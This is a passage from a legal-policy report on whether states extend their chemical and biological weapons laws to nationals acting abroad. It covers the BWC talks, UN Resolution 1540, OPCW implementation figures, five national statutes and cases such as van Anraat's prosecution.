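The new body on compliance and verification proposed in the draft might be a more promising route. It could itself develop binding measures and would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in the early 2030s. But under the draft, such measures should be "clearly tied to specific obligations under the Convention". That is a problem for verifying laws on nationals abroad, because the BWC contains no specific obligation on them.

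Negotiators have since rewritten much of the document, so the October 2025 wording may not survive. CBW Events (2025), Richard Guthrie's reporting service, noted that about half of the text had formal agreement when the December 2025 session closed. The group met again in February and August 2026. Guthrie reported in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) that the seventh revision of the latest draft went out on 27 August, with 93.5 per cent of the text agreed formally or in informal talks.

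That figure overstates how close the group is to a result. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and no state has to stand by it if the document as a whole fails, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned references to legally binding measures on verification. Guthrie describes other disputes over economic sanctions, the funding of technical cooperation and the powers of the annual meeting, but does not mention criminal law for nationals.

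The group's last session before its mandate runs out will take place in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026. If the group adopts a report, the Tenth Review Conference will consider it in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### Resolution 1540

While the BWC talks were stalled, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to give binding orders in response to a threat to peace, so the resolution binds every UN member, including those outside the BWC and the CWC. The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery.

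Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540 forbids states from supporting non-State actors that try to obtain or use these weapons. A footnote defines a non-State actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires each state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit "any non-State actor" from manufacturing, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons, in particular for terrorist purposes. The laws must also cover attempts and anyone who acts as an accomplice, assists or provides finance. This fills most of the gaps in Article IV of the BWC, and the United Nations recommends that states implement the two together by adding transport and finance to the offences in their biological weapons law. The CWC's nationality clause requires a state only to have a law, whereas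 Resolution 1540 also requires the state to enforce its laws, though prosecutors still decide on individual cases.

Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over materials that could go into a weapon. States must account for and guard these materials, police their borders, control exports and trans-shipment, and set criminal or civil penalties for breaches of the export rules. They must also act against illicit brokering, in which a middleman arranges a sale between two other parties and may never handle the goods.

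Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution alters the rights and obligations of parties to the existing weapons treaties. The CWC's nationality clause therefore continues to bind its parties, and the resolution does not add a similar clause to the BWC. Paragraph 8 calls on states to promote those treaties, adopt the national rules needed to comply with them and inform industry of its obligations. The Council used "decides" in paragraphs 1 to 3 and 5, but in paragraph 8 it used "calls upon", which is normally the language of recommendation.

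The definition of a non-State actor makes the resolution wider than the CWC's clause, because an "entity" can be a company, but also narrower, because it leaves out people who work for governments. If the microbiologist takes a job in another state's official weapons programme, he or she is acting under that state's authority, and paragraph 2 probably does not apply, unless the programme's illegality means that authority is not "lawful". The CWC's nationality clause, however, would clearly cover a national who made nerve agent for the same government.

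### The Khan network

The Council's concern with private traffickers owed a great deal to Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. Over many years he and his associates sold centrifuge technology, which can enrich uranium for a bomb, to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The business had a coordinator in Dubai, engineers and suppliers from several European countries, and a factory in Malaysia that made components. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him. (Several countries later put his associates on trial, with mixed results.)

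The network had placed much of its work in countries with weak laws. Malaysia, for example, had no comprehensive law on strategic exports at the time. Treaties that bind only governments were of little use against people who said they were not acting for any government, and national laws that applied only within a country's own territory could each cover only part of the operation.

The affair was only one cause of the resolution. Fear of terrorists with unconventional weapons had been growing since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President George W. Bush had asked the General Assembly for a measure of this kind in September 2003, before the *BBC China* seizure. The exposure of the network gave the sponsors a concrete case during the months of drafting, when they needed to persuade doubtful governments that private trafficking was a real and current problem.

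### The objection that the Council was legislating

Many governments objected to the Security Council imposing Resolution 1540, even when they shared its aim. The Council usually responds to a particular crisis, for example by imposing sanctions on one country, but this resolution sets general rules for every state, with no end date. Such rules normally come from a treaty, which a government can refuse to sign and a parliament can refuse to approve. Instead, a Council of fifteen states, five of them with a veto, required all 191 UN members to pass criminal laws. India told the Council that it would not accept externally prescribed norms on matters that belonged to its parliament. Pakistan, a Council member that voted for the resolution, agreed with other critics that the Council could not legislate for the world.

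The sponsors answered that the gap needed closing urgently, and that a treaty would take years to negotiate and the states of most concern might then stay out of it. They also had a precedent in Resolution 1373, adopted shortly after the attacks of September 2001, in which the Council had ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Before the vote on Resolution 1540, the Council held an open debate in which dozens of non-members spoke. The resolution also leaves each state to write its own laws by its own procedures.

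The sponsors have the stronger legal argument. The Charter lets the Council decide what threatens peace and what measures to take, and it does not require the threat to come from a single country. States have also largely accepted the resolution. The 2011 BWC Review Conference, which worked by consensus and included many of the original critics, recalled that the resolution "places obligations on all states" and called it consistent with the convention. The objection about consent is harder to dismiss, and it probably helps explain why the resolution is so general. The Council already faced complaints about interfering with parliaments, so it had good reason not to dictate how far each state's criminal law should extend.

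### Does "any non-State actor" include nationals abroad?

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 does not mention nationality or territory. Read literally, "any non-State actor" means every private person, so every state would have to make it a crime for a Brazilian to build a biological weapon in Norway. No weapons treaty requires universal jurisdiction on that scale, and states have not understood the resolution this way. Some limit must therefore be implied, and the dispute is over whether the duty covers only conduct on a state's territory or also its nationals' conduct abroad.

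The argument for covering nationals abroad is that Resolution 1540 requires "effective" laws. The Security Council was responding to a network whose members worked outside their own countries, in places with weak laws. If every state legislated only for its own territory, a microbiologist could move to a country that had not passed the required laws and work on weapons there without committing an offence. A government could reasonably conclude that its law is not effective unless it covers citizens who do this.

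The case against a duty to cover nationals abroad is stronger. Less than three years earlier, in Resolution 1373, the Council had required states to criminalise the provision of funds "by their nationals or in their territories". It could have used comparable words in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 but did not. The word "appropriate" also leaves states some discretion over the scope of their laws, and a country with a territorial legal tradition could argue that a territorial statute is appropriate if every other country has one too. Resolution 1540 permits states to cover their nationals abroad, and its purpose encourages this, but it probably does not oblige them to.

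The Council created the 1540 Committee, on which all Council members sit, to follow up the resolution. The Committee records each state's laws in a matrix, a standard form that its experts fill in from national reports and other official information. In the version that the Committee used for many years, the part on paragraph 2 had a row for each prohibited activity, such as manufacture, possession and finance, to record whether national law prohibited it and penalised violators. That part had no separate row for acts abroad, but a row headed "extraterritorial applicability" appeared under paragraph 3, among the border and export controls.

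That arrangement suggests that the Committee associated conduct abroad mainly with trade, where a broker may commit the whole offence from another country. A state could fill every row on paragraph 2 with a statute that applies only within its territory. However, the matrix is weak evidence of what the resolution means, because the Committee describes it as a reference tool and not a measure of compliance, and a blank row does not establish a breach.

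In November 2022 the Council extended the Committee's mandate to 30 November 2032 and told it to conduct a comprehensive review of the resolution's implementation before December 2027. The Committee could use that review to find out which biological weapons laws cover nationals abroad, and to add the question to its matrix. The Council would have to adopt another resolution to make such coverage compulsory.

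## How many states enacted the duty, and in what form

By 31 July 2025, 132 of the CWC's 193 States Parties had told the OPCW that their criminal law on chemical weapons fully covers their nationals abroad. OPCW (2025) lists another nine whose law covers them in part. The other 52 states, or 27 per cent, had no such law on record 28 years after the convention entered into force.

Some of the 52 have a chemical weapons law that does not cover nationals abroad, and others have reported no chemical weapons law at all. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, classify states by whether they have adopted the "initial measures", the minimum legislation expected of every party. The seven measures are definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, the extension of criminal law to nationals abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority to deal with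 the OPCW. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 130 states had all seven, 36 had legislation covering some of them, and 27 had reported no legislation. Combining these totals with the figures on nationals abroad gives the following breakdown, which assumes that a state with no reported legislation has not extended its criminal law to nationals abroad.

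| Legislation reported | Does it cover nationals abroad? | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All initial measures | In full | 130 |
| Some initial measures | In full | 2 |
| Some initial measures | In part | 9 |
| Some initial measures | No | 25 |
| None | No | 27 |

Nearly half of the 52 therefore have some relevant legislation but have not applied it to their nationals abroad. The OPCW counted 150 states with full criminal penalties for chemical weapons, nine more than had extended their law to nationals abroad in full or in part. On these figures, at least nine states would punish a chemist for making a nerve agent at home but have no recorded law that punishes one of their nationals for the same work abroad.

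The 130 states in the first row include the five permanent members of the Security Council, along with Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. These countries train and employ a large share of the world's chemists, so national laws on acts abroad probably cover well over 68 per cent of the people with the skills to make chemical weapons.

### The count since 1998

In November 1998, about eighteen months after the CWC entered into force, the OPCW found the extension to nationals' conduct abroad in only 18 national laws. The convention then had 119 States Parties, and 40 of them had reported on their legislation. Some of the texts were still being translated, and the OPCW did not say how many it had reviewed, so the exact share of reviewed laws that contained the extension cannot be calculated. The 18 laws represent 15 per cent of the parties at the time. This is a minimum, because some of the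 79 states that had not reported may also have had such laws.

The OPCW also judged that 26 of the texts looked comprehensive enough for a state to implement the convention effectively at home. At least eight of those 26 must have left out conduct by nationals abroad, perhaps because the governments' lawyers were used to criminal law that applied only within the state's borders.

At their First Review Conference in spring 2003, the States Parties agreed that national legislation needed a plan of action. The Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, adopted the plan on 24 October 2003. The Conference asked each government that lacked the necessary laws to set target dates for the steps towards enacting them, with its November 2005 session as the deadline. It also asked governments to send the Secretariat the full text of their laws, and the Secretariat and other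 states offered help with drafting.

Many states missed the deadline. The Conference responded in November 2005 by stressing that it was "imperative" for them to meet their obligations without delay. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) still cites that decision. In 2009 the Conference invited the Secretariat to report on the subject every year. The States Parties agreed on the present criteria in 2013 because they considered the old ones obsolete and ineffective. The current series on nationals abroad begins that year.

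The table below shows the series for the years with an available published total. The first figure comes from the 2025 overview. The next totals come from OPCW (2019) for 2018, OPCW (2021) for 2020, OPCW (2022) for 2022 and OPCW (2024) for 2023. The total for 2024 comes from OPCW (2024), the following year's edition of the same report.

| Year | States that had extended their law | Share of parties | Extended in part |
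| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 122 | 65% | Not available |
| 2018 | 129 | 67% | No separate total |
| 2019 | 126 | 65% | No separate total |
| 2020 | 124 | 64% | No separate total |
| 2022 | 126 | 65% | No separate total |
| 2023 | 130 | 67% | 8 |
| 2024 | 131 | 68% | 7 |
| 2025 | 132 | 68% | 9 |

The number of known laws rose by more than 100 between 1998 and 2013, and by ten over the next twelve years. At the later pace, the remaining 61 states would need more than 70 years to enact theirs.

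The action plan probably contributed to the faster growth before 2013, since it gave governments a deadline and practical help. But the convention also gained 70 parties in that period, and in April 2004, six months after the Conference adopted the plan, Resolution 1540 obliged every UN member to legislate against private weapons work. The OPCW also used different criteria before 2013. The totals therefore don't show how many of the new laws resulted from the plan.

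Growth since 2013 may also have been a little faster than the table suggests. In 2019 the OPCW published a single total of 126 without explaining whether it included states such as Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which its country-by-country table marked as having extended their law only in part. If the 2013 total also included partial laws, it should be compared with the 141 states that had a full or partial law in 2025. The increase is then 19, still fewer than two states a year.

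### How the OPCW collects the answers

The OPCW relies on governments to report on themselves. Each year the Secretariat sends every State Party a diplomatic note with a form covering each of the measures. In 2025, 136 states replied. For the other 57, the Secretariat generally repeated the answer it already had, which might be several years old.

Only 53 states replied in 2014 and the same number in 2015, so the figures for those years consisted mostly of old answers. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2024) recorded 140 replies, the most so far. However, the states with the least legislation are the least likely to respond. Of the 29 states that had reported no implementing law in 2024, 14 answered the note. A year later, nine of the 27 such states answered.

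Some governments have reported a less complete set of laws than they had the year before, and the Secretariat has had to ask which version is right. A few states' answers about extending their laws to nationals abroad, among other measures, conflicted with earlier information. The OPCW attributes such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping. Some national authorities have told it that they lack a full overview of their country's laws on the convention, and ministries may not inform them of changes.

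The total fell from 129 in 2018 to 124 in 2020, probably because officials looked at the law again and corrected earlier answers. Parliaments rarely repeal a ban on chemical weapons, and it seems unlikely that five of them stopped applying one to their nationals abroad. Since 2020, governments have been able to reply through an online platform that gives access to their previous submissions, which makes conflicting answers easier to spot. In 2025, 40 per cent of submissions came through it.

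China's entry also changed, and the reason is unclear. In the 2019 table, China had a mark for nearly every measure but none for nationals abroad. By 2025 the OPCW counted it among the states with all the initial measures. China's Criminal Law had applied to crimes committed by Chinese citizens abroad since at least 1997, so the change may reflect a new description of an old law. Iraq's entry changed in the same way, but a legal change is more plausible there because Iraq sent the OPCW new or updated legislation in the year to July 2025.

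Reassessment can also change the overall total of complete laws. The total rose from 128 to 130 in 2025 because the Secretariat added the Philippines and Samoa after considering their latest submissions and reviewing what it knew about their legal systems. In *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) welcomed the increase but told the States Parties that much work remained. They spoke for two non-governmental organisations, AFRICSIS and VERTIC, which helps governments draft laws to implement treaties. Their figures came from the OPCW, so they are not an independent check on the count.

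### What a "yes" proves

Under the OPCW's definition, a state gets a full mark if it has extended the penal legislation that implements the convention's prohibitions to "any activity undertaken anywhere by natural persons possessing its nationality". The definition closely follows the convention's nationality clause. A full mark is good evidence that the government believes it has such a law and that the Secretariat has found no reason to disagree.

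A state's answer is weaker evidence that the law would work in court. The Secretariat examines legislation mostly when a state asks it to, and in the year to July 2025 it reviewed draft or existing texts from six countries. By then 159 states had supplied the text of some or all of their measures and the other 34 had supplied none, so an outside lawyer could check many of the answers.

A partial mark is even harder to interpret, because the OPCW defines it only as a measure that the state has "partially implemented". The published total would not distinguish between a country that covers its citizens' use of chemical weapons abroad but not their production and one that covers everything but only under certain conditions.

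Even a law that fully extends to nationals abroad covers only the conduct that the domestic offence prohibits. In November 2019 the States Parties added several groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, including the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in Salisbury, England, the year before. The change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 states had brought it into their law or needed no amendment, 12 were doing so, and the other 99 had either not acted or not informed the OPCW. At least 50 of the 132 states with a full mark for nationals abroad must therefore have a list that is outdated or not confirmed as current.

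If a state's list of Schedule 1 chemicals is outdated, prosecutors may be unable to charge a citizen who made a Novichok agent abroad with making a Schedule 1 chemical, a simpler charge that may not require proof of purpose. They might still be able to prosecute the citizen on another charge.

The count also leaves out legal conditions on prosecution, such as double criminality or a minister's consent. It does not include the maximum sentence or whether anyone has ever brought a case, so a state can receive a full mark even if it does not intend to investigate what its citizens do abroad.

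A blank calls for the same caution, because the government may have a suitable law that nobody has reported, or a general statute on murder, poisoning or terrorism that already applies to its citizens abroad. A general statute would help prosecute someone who had used a weapon or was plotting to, but it might not cover a chemist who had only made one.

### Which states are missing

The gaps are mainly in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and parts of Asia. The OPCW's overview gives regional totals for the initial measures as a whole, but not for laws covering nationals abroad.

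| Regional group | Parties | All initial measures | Some | None reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 |

Libya and Syria are among the 27 states with no reported legislation. Both joined the convention only after years of outside pressure, and both had chemical weapons programmes, so each has citizens who once worked on such weapons. After Syria's government changed in December 2024, the Secretariat contacted the new authorities about their duties, including those under Article VII.

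Twenty-five of the 27 states had told the OPCW at some point that they were working on a draft. Only Eritrea and Papua New Guinea had either not started or not provided current information. A draft can remain in a ministry for years, however, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia reported that they had abandoned an earlier draft and would start again.

The OPCW gives mostly mundane reasons for the delay. Governments have more urgent business, elections replace politicians who knew about the treaty, ministries disagree or fail to coordinate, and some countries have nobody with the expertise to write the law. These reasons concern the legislation as a whole. The OPCW does not report that any government refuses on principle to cover its nationals abroad, though some of the 25 states with incomplete laws may have that objection.

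Every State Party except Somalia has named a national authority, which is another of the initial measures. A government can usually do that by administrative decision, but changing the reach of the criminal law normally takes an act of parliament. This difference probably helps explain why fewer states have extended their criminal law to their nationals' conduct abroad.

The Secretariat has tried to speed up legislation with drafting advice, regional conferences and partnerships between national authorities. In the year to July 2025 it also arranged a visit for four senior decision makers from one country, to persuade them that the legislation mattered. Walsh and colleagues also favoured direct help for individual states, including mentoring by other governments. Such help suits countries that lack staff or expertise, but it can do little where politicians have decided that chemical weapons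 are not a priority.

### Why biological weapons have no equivalent figure

Nobody surveys the BWC's parties on their national laws, so the closest equivalent to the OPCW's count is the 1540 Committee's matrices. In its 2022 comprehensive review, the Committee found that the matrices recorded 58 per cent of all possible measures for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for biological weapons.

These percentages combine many different measures, so they do not show how many states cover their nationals abroad. A country could score well by securing its laboratories and policing its exports even if its ban on biological weapons applied only within its territory. Even a count of the matrix's row on conduct abroad, which has long been listed among the trade controls, would not give the number of states that punish their nationals for making a biological weapon in another country.

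The figures suggest that biological weapons legislation is less developed overall, as one would expect given that the OPCW has spent more than two decades pressing governments to pass laws on chemical weapons. But the eight-point gap may partly reflect better record-keeping on chemical weapons, because officials who fill in the OPCW's form every year already know where to find the relevant provisions.

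The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and VERTIC run a public database of national measures that implement the BWC. Readers can use it to look up what a particular country has done, but it is not an annual survey of laws on nationals abroad. Turning it into one would require difficult decisions about which laws to count. In many countries the penal code already applies to serious crimes that citizens commit anywhere, so a legislature that adds biological weapons to the code need not mention nationals. A search limited to special clauses in biological weapons statutes would miss these laws.

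Chemical weapons laws cover nationals' conduct abroad in 132 states. The number is probably lower for biological weapons, because the BWC does not expressly require states to cover such conduct. But many countries ban both kinds of weapon in the same statute, with the same rules on acts abroad, so the difference may be smaller than the BWC's weaker requirements suggest.

### Five national laws

Legislatures have used two methods to cover their nationals' conduct abroad. Some put a special clause in the weapons law, as is usual in common-law countries. Others rely on a general rule in the penal code about crimes by citizens abroad. The second method takes less drafting, but any conditions the code attaches to such cases then apply to weapons offences too.

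The United States, Britain, Germany and India have special clauses covering their nationals' conduct abroad. Brazil appears to rely on its penal code for most acts abroad. The table compares the five countries' main weapons laws, but the Brazilian entry covers only chemical weapons.

| Law | Individuals covered abroad | Companies | Double criminality | Consent to a charge | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
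| United States: 18 U.S.C. 229 (chemical) and 175 (biological) | US nationals, and anyone who targets them | Probably not, for work done wholly abroad | Not required | None in the statutes | Chemical: any term of years, or death if someone dies. Biological: life |
| United Kingdom: Chemical Weapons Act 1996 and Biological Weapons Act 1974 | UK nationals of several kinds | Those incorporated in the UK | Not required | Attorney General | Life |
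| Germany: War Weapons Control Act | Germans | No criminal liability, but fines are possible | Expressly excluded | None | 15 years |
| India: Weapons of Mass Destruction Act 2005 | Indian citizens and government staff | Indian companies | Not required | Central government | Life |
| Brazil: Law 11.254 of 2005, with the Penal Code | Brazilians who enter Brazil after the act | Administrative sanctions only | Required | None for Brazilian suspects | 10 years |

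#### Who counts as a national

The American statutes use immigration law's definition of a national, which covers citizens and a small group of non-citizens who owe permanent allegiance to the United States, such as most people born in American Samoa. A foreigner with permanent residence is generally not a national, even after decades in the country. Both statutes also apply when the victim is an American, so a foreigner who used a chemical weapon against an American abroad could face charges in the United States.

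British law defines nationality more broadly. Both acts apply abroad to British citizens and several other groups, including British Nationals (Overseas), who hold a status Britain created for people from Hong Kong. They can commit the British offence in a third country without ever having lived in Britain, whereas a French chemist who has settled in London does not commit it by doing the same work abroad.

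India's 2005 act, which exists alongside an earlier statute on the CWC, prohibits unlawful work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It expressly applies to Indian citizens outside India and to people in government service in India or abroad. It also provides that anyone who commits one of its offences abroad can be dealt with as if they had committed it in India. Read literally, that provision covers foreigners with no connection to India, though a court might well interpret it more narrowly.

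#### Companies

Britain's Chemical Weapons Act, like its biological weapons law, covers conduct abroad by companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. India's act goes further by naming companies that have associates, branches or subsidiaries outside the country. It clearly covers an Indian parent company that works through an office abroad, but it is unclear whether the foreign subsidiary is itself liable.

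The American chemical weapons statute does not clearly cover a company's acts abroad. Its definition of "person" includes corporations, so a company can commit the offence in the United States. For acts abroad, the offender has to be a "national", and the definition, taken from immigration law, refers to citizenship and permanent allegiance, which are difficult to apply to a corporation. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against the company for anything it did in the United States, such as ordering equipment or sending money.

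German criminal law does not apply to companies, but if a manager commits the offence, the authorities can impose a separate regulatory fine on the firm and take its profits. Brazil's 2005 law provides for administrative sanctions against companies, including fines, but reserves imprisonment for individuals. The OPCW's figures do not reflect these differences.

#### Double criminality

Germany's act has the clearest rule, which applies its offences to Germans abroad "regardless of the law of the place". The American, British and Indian laws have the same effect without an explicit rule, because none of them makes the charge depend on foreign law.

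Brazil's Penal Code allows a citizen to be tried for an ordinary crime committed abroad only if the suspect enters Brazil, the act was also a crime where it took place, and the offence is one for which Brazil would allow extradition. A foreign acquittal, a sentence already served abroad or a pardon prevents the trial. The 2005 law on chemical weapons does not appear to remove these conditions. A Brazilian chemist who worked on chemical weapons in a country where that is not a crime would therefore probably escape conviction.

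Yet the OPCW gave Brazil a full mark for nationals abroad in its 2019 table and still listed it as having all the initial measures in 2025. Brazil's law covers its nationals in most of the world, since the great majority of States Parties now punish chemical weapons work. A home state's law matters most where local criminal law has gaps, but Brazil's fails in up to 43 States Parties without full criminal penalties of their own, and perhaps in the handful of countries outside the convention.

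A double criminality condition is hard to reconcile with the nationality clause, which covers prohibited activity "undertaken anywhere". Brazil could reply that the CWC lets each state act in accordance with its constitutional processes, but that phrase concerns how a state adopts its laws, and international law would not prevent Brazil from making an exception for chemical weapons. Other countries have taken a middle course. France's penal code, for instance, requires double criminality for less serious offences committed by its citizens abroad, but not for the most serious class.

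#### Consent and discretion

In England and Wales, prosecutions for the main weapons offences require the consent of the Attorney General, a member of the government. India requires the central government's approval before a court can try such a case. These rules prevent a private person or a local prosecutor from causing a diplomatic dispute, and they let the government consider whether a trial would expose secret intelligence. They also allow ministers to block an embarrassing case, for example one against a citizen who had worked for an ally.

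Even without such a rule, all of these governments can in practice decline to prosecute the chemist. American prosecutors have wide discretion over whom they charge, and the Justice Department has internal approval procedures for national security cases. German prosecutors must normally pursue a crime when they have enough evidence, but the code of criminal procedure allows them to drop cases about acts committed abroad.

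#### Penalties

The maximum sentences range from ten years in Brazil to death in the United States. Under US law, someone who makes a biological weapon can receive a life sentence even if nobody is harmed. For a chemical weapon, the statute allows "any term of years" and reserves death or life imprisonment for cases in which somebody dies.

The death penalty can make a case harder to bring, because many countries that have abolished it will not extradite a suspect unless the United States promises not to impose it. American prosecutors can usually solve this problem by giving that assurance, but they then have to give up the harshest sentence Congress provided.

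Germany's act has a lower maximum sentence than Britain's but covers more careless conduct. The normal sentence is two to fifteen years in prison, or three months to five years in less serious cases. Producing or trading in these weapons through negligence carries up to three years or a fine. The American statutes require the accused to have acted knowingly, so a German supplier who should have realised what a foreign customer was building, but did not, may face a charge that an American supplier in the same position would avoid.

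## Who has been prosecuted

It is unclear whether any court has convicted someone under a law implementing the CWC's nationality clause, or its biological counterpart, for work done abroad. None of the prominent cases is such a conviction, but one in a lower court could easily have escaped notice in other countries. The OPCW's yearly reports count laws but not trials, and the BWC has no organisation that could count either. In its latest note on counter-terrorism, the OPCW (2026) discusses the criminalisation of chemical weapons work and mentions no convictions, but the note is mostly about training courses and might have left them out.

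Prosecutors have used these laws against people who acted at home. In 2010 a British court sentenced Ian Davison to ten years in prison for offences that included producing a chemical weapon. He had made the poison ricin in County Durham. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf also gave ten years to a Tunisian man who had made ricin in his Cologne flat. American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the chemical weapons statute for spreading toxic chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of a woman who had had an affair with Bond's husband. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that the statute did not cover such a local crime. In all three cases, the police could reach the suspect and the evidence without another country's help.

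### Frans van Anraat

The fullest judgments on supplying a foreign chemical weapons programme concern Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical with civilian uses that is also the starting material for the last stage of making mustard gas. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he bought more than 1,100 tonnes of it in the United States and Japan between April 1984 and August 1988 and supplied it through companies in several countries. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against its own Kurdish population. Its chemical attack on the town of Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands of people.

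Van Anraat later lived in Iraq and returned to the Netherlands only after the American-led invasion of 2003. Dutch police arrested him in December 2004. Prosecutors charged him with aiding genocide against the Kurds or, in the alternative, aiding war crimes against them, and with aiding war crimes in Iran.

They could not have used a law implementing the CWC, because governments did not sign the convention until 1993 and a criminal statute cannot normally apply to earlier acts. Export law was probably unsuitable too, since he had bought the chemical outside the Netherlands and the time limit for such a charge had probably run out. War crimes law avoided both problems and allowed a much longer sentence.

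The Dutch Supreme Court held that the War Crimes Act gave Dutch courts universal jurisdiction over the offences van Anraat was charged with, so he could have been prosecuted even if he had not been Dutch.

#### What the court had to prove

The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that in a 2003 magazine interview, van Anraat admitted supplying the chemicals but denied knowing that they were going to Iraq or would become poison gas. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected this denial. It found that he knew Iraq was turning his thiodiglycol into mustard gas, was in a long war, and had already used such gas, so he must have known that Iraq would probably use it again.

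The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide. Some international tribunals require an accomplice to know that the main offender means to destroy a group. Dutch law requires only that the accomplice knowingly took a reasonable chance of this. The court found that the evidence did not meet even the Dutch standard, so it did not decide which standard applied.

The prosecution also had to connect his chemicals to the attacks. Dutch law requires only that an accomplice's help made the crime easier, and his contribution went well beyond that. He supplied at least 38 per cent of Iraq's thiodiglycol between 1980 and 1988, and from 1985 Iraq relied on him entirely for the chemical. The court concluded that the gas attacks of 1987 and 1988 depended "to a decisive extent if not totally" on his deliveries.

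JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reported that the Supreme Court also inferred intent from the fact that he remained Iraq's only supplier after the Halabja attack. This can only have been a small part of the evidence, because the Court of Appeal dated his last deliveries to the spring of 1988, around the time of the attack.

A weapons offence avoids some of these requirements. If a Dutch trader did the same today, prosecutors could rely on the CWC's ban on assisting a weapons programme. They would still have to prove what the trader knew, but they would not need to prove that an attack took place or trace the chemical to it, and they could act before anyone died.

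#### Sentence and appeals

The trial court sentenced van Anraat to fifteen years in December 2005. On appeal the prosecution asked for fifteen again, but in May 2007 the Court of Appeal sentenced him to seventeen. The limit for a single count of complicity was fifteen years, but repetition of the offence raised it to twenty. The judges gave some weight to his age and the passage of time. They also wanted to warn anyone trading in weapons or their raw materials that carelessness could lead to a long prison sentence.

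Before the Supreme Court, van Anraat argued that Dutch courts had no jurisdiction over a war that did not involve the Netherlands, and that the phrase "laws and customs of war" was too vague to support a conviction. He said the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war, had lost its force because states had since used nuclear weapons and napalm. He also argued that Saddam Hussein had immunity as head of state, and that a court unable to try Saddam could not try his accomplice. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in June 2009 but cut his sentence by six months because the proceedings had taken so long. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in July 2010.

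The trial court awarded the victims compensation, but the Court of Appeal found their claims unsuitable for a criminal case, so they had to sue Van Anraat. They won in 2013, and according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Decision that Van Anraat must pay compensation to victims of chemical attacks*, an appeal court upheld the ruling in full. The International Crimes Database records a December 2010 order for him to pay the state 3,493 euros and a 2012 request by the prosecutor to confiscate more than a million.

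### Crimes that began at home

In the best-known German case, a court in Mannheim sentenced Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, the head of Imhausen-Chemie, to five years in prison in June 1990 for illegal exports and tax evasion connected with the Rabta plant in Libya. He had organised the deliveries from Germany, under cover of a supposed project in Hong Kong, so jurisdiction was territorial, and export and tax law were sufficient. Germany enacted its ban on chemical weapons work abroad that November, too late to apply to him.

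A court in Antwerp, Belgium, convicted three companies in February 2019 over shipments of isopropanol to Syria and Lebanon between 2014 and 2016. Isopropanol is a common solvent that is also used to make sarin, and European Union rules required a licence to send it to Syria in high concentration. The firms, a chemicals trader and two businesses that handled transport and customs, did not have one. The court fined them and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. Jurisdiction was again territorial because the goods had left from Belgium. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone intended to make a weapon. A law on exports from Belgium would have been harder to apply to a Belgian firm that bought the solvent in Asia and shipped it directly to Syria.

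The South African case of *S v Basson* concerned killings planned at home and carried out abroad. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, had run Project Coast, the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological weapons programme. Prosecutors accused him, among other crimes, of conspiring in South Africa to murder opponents of the government in other countries, including Namibia. The trial judge dismissed those conspiracy charges, reasoning that the conspiracy statute did not cover murders to be committed abroad, and in 2002 acquitted Basson of the remaining charges.

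In 2005 the Constitutional Court held that the judge had been wrong about the conspiracy charges against Basson, which were brought under an ordinary conspiracy statute, the Riotous Assemblies Act. South African courts could try the charges because the alleged agreements had a real and substantial connection with South Africa. Basson was South African, but jurisdiction rested on the agreements having been made in South Africa. Prosecutors decided not to charge him again, so the ruling did not lead to a conviction.

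### The Khan network in six countries

The Khan network shows more clearly than any biological or chemical case how differently states treat members of the same enterprise. It dealt in nuclear technology, so neither the CWC nor the BWC applied, but prosecutors faced the same problems of nationality and evidence.

| Person | State that acted | Basis and law | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Q. Khan, Pakistani | Pakistan | No prosecution | Pardon in 2004, then house arrest until 2009 |
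| B. S. A. Tahir, Sri Lankan, the coordinator in Dubai | Malaysia | Presence in Malaysia; internal security law | Four years' detention without trial |
| Gotthard Lerch, German | Germany | Nationality and some links to German territory; weapons and export law | Five and a half years, in 2008 |
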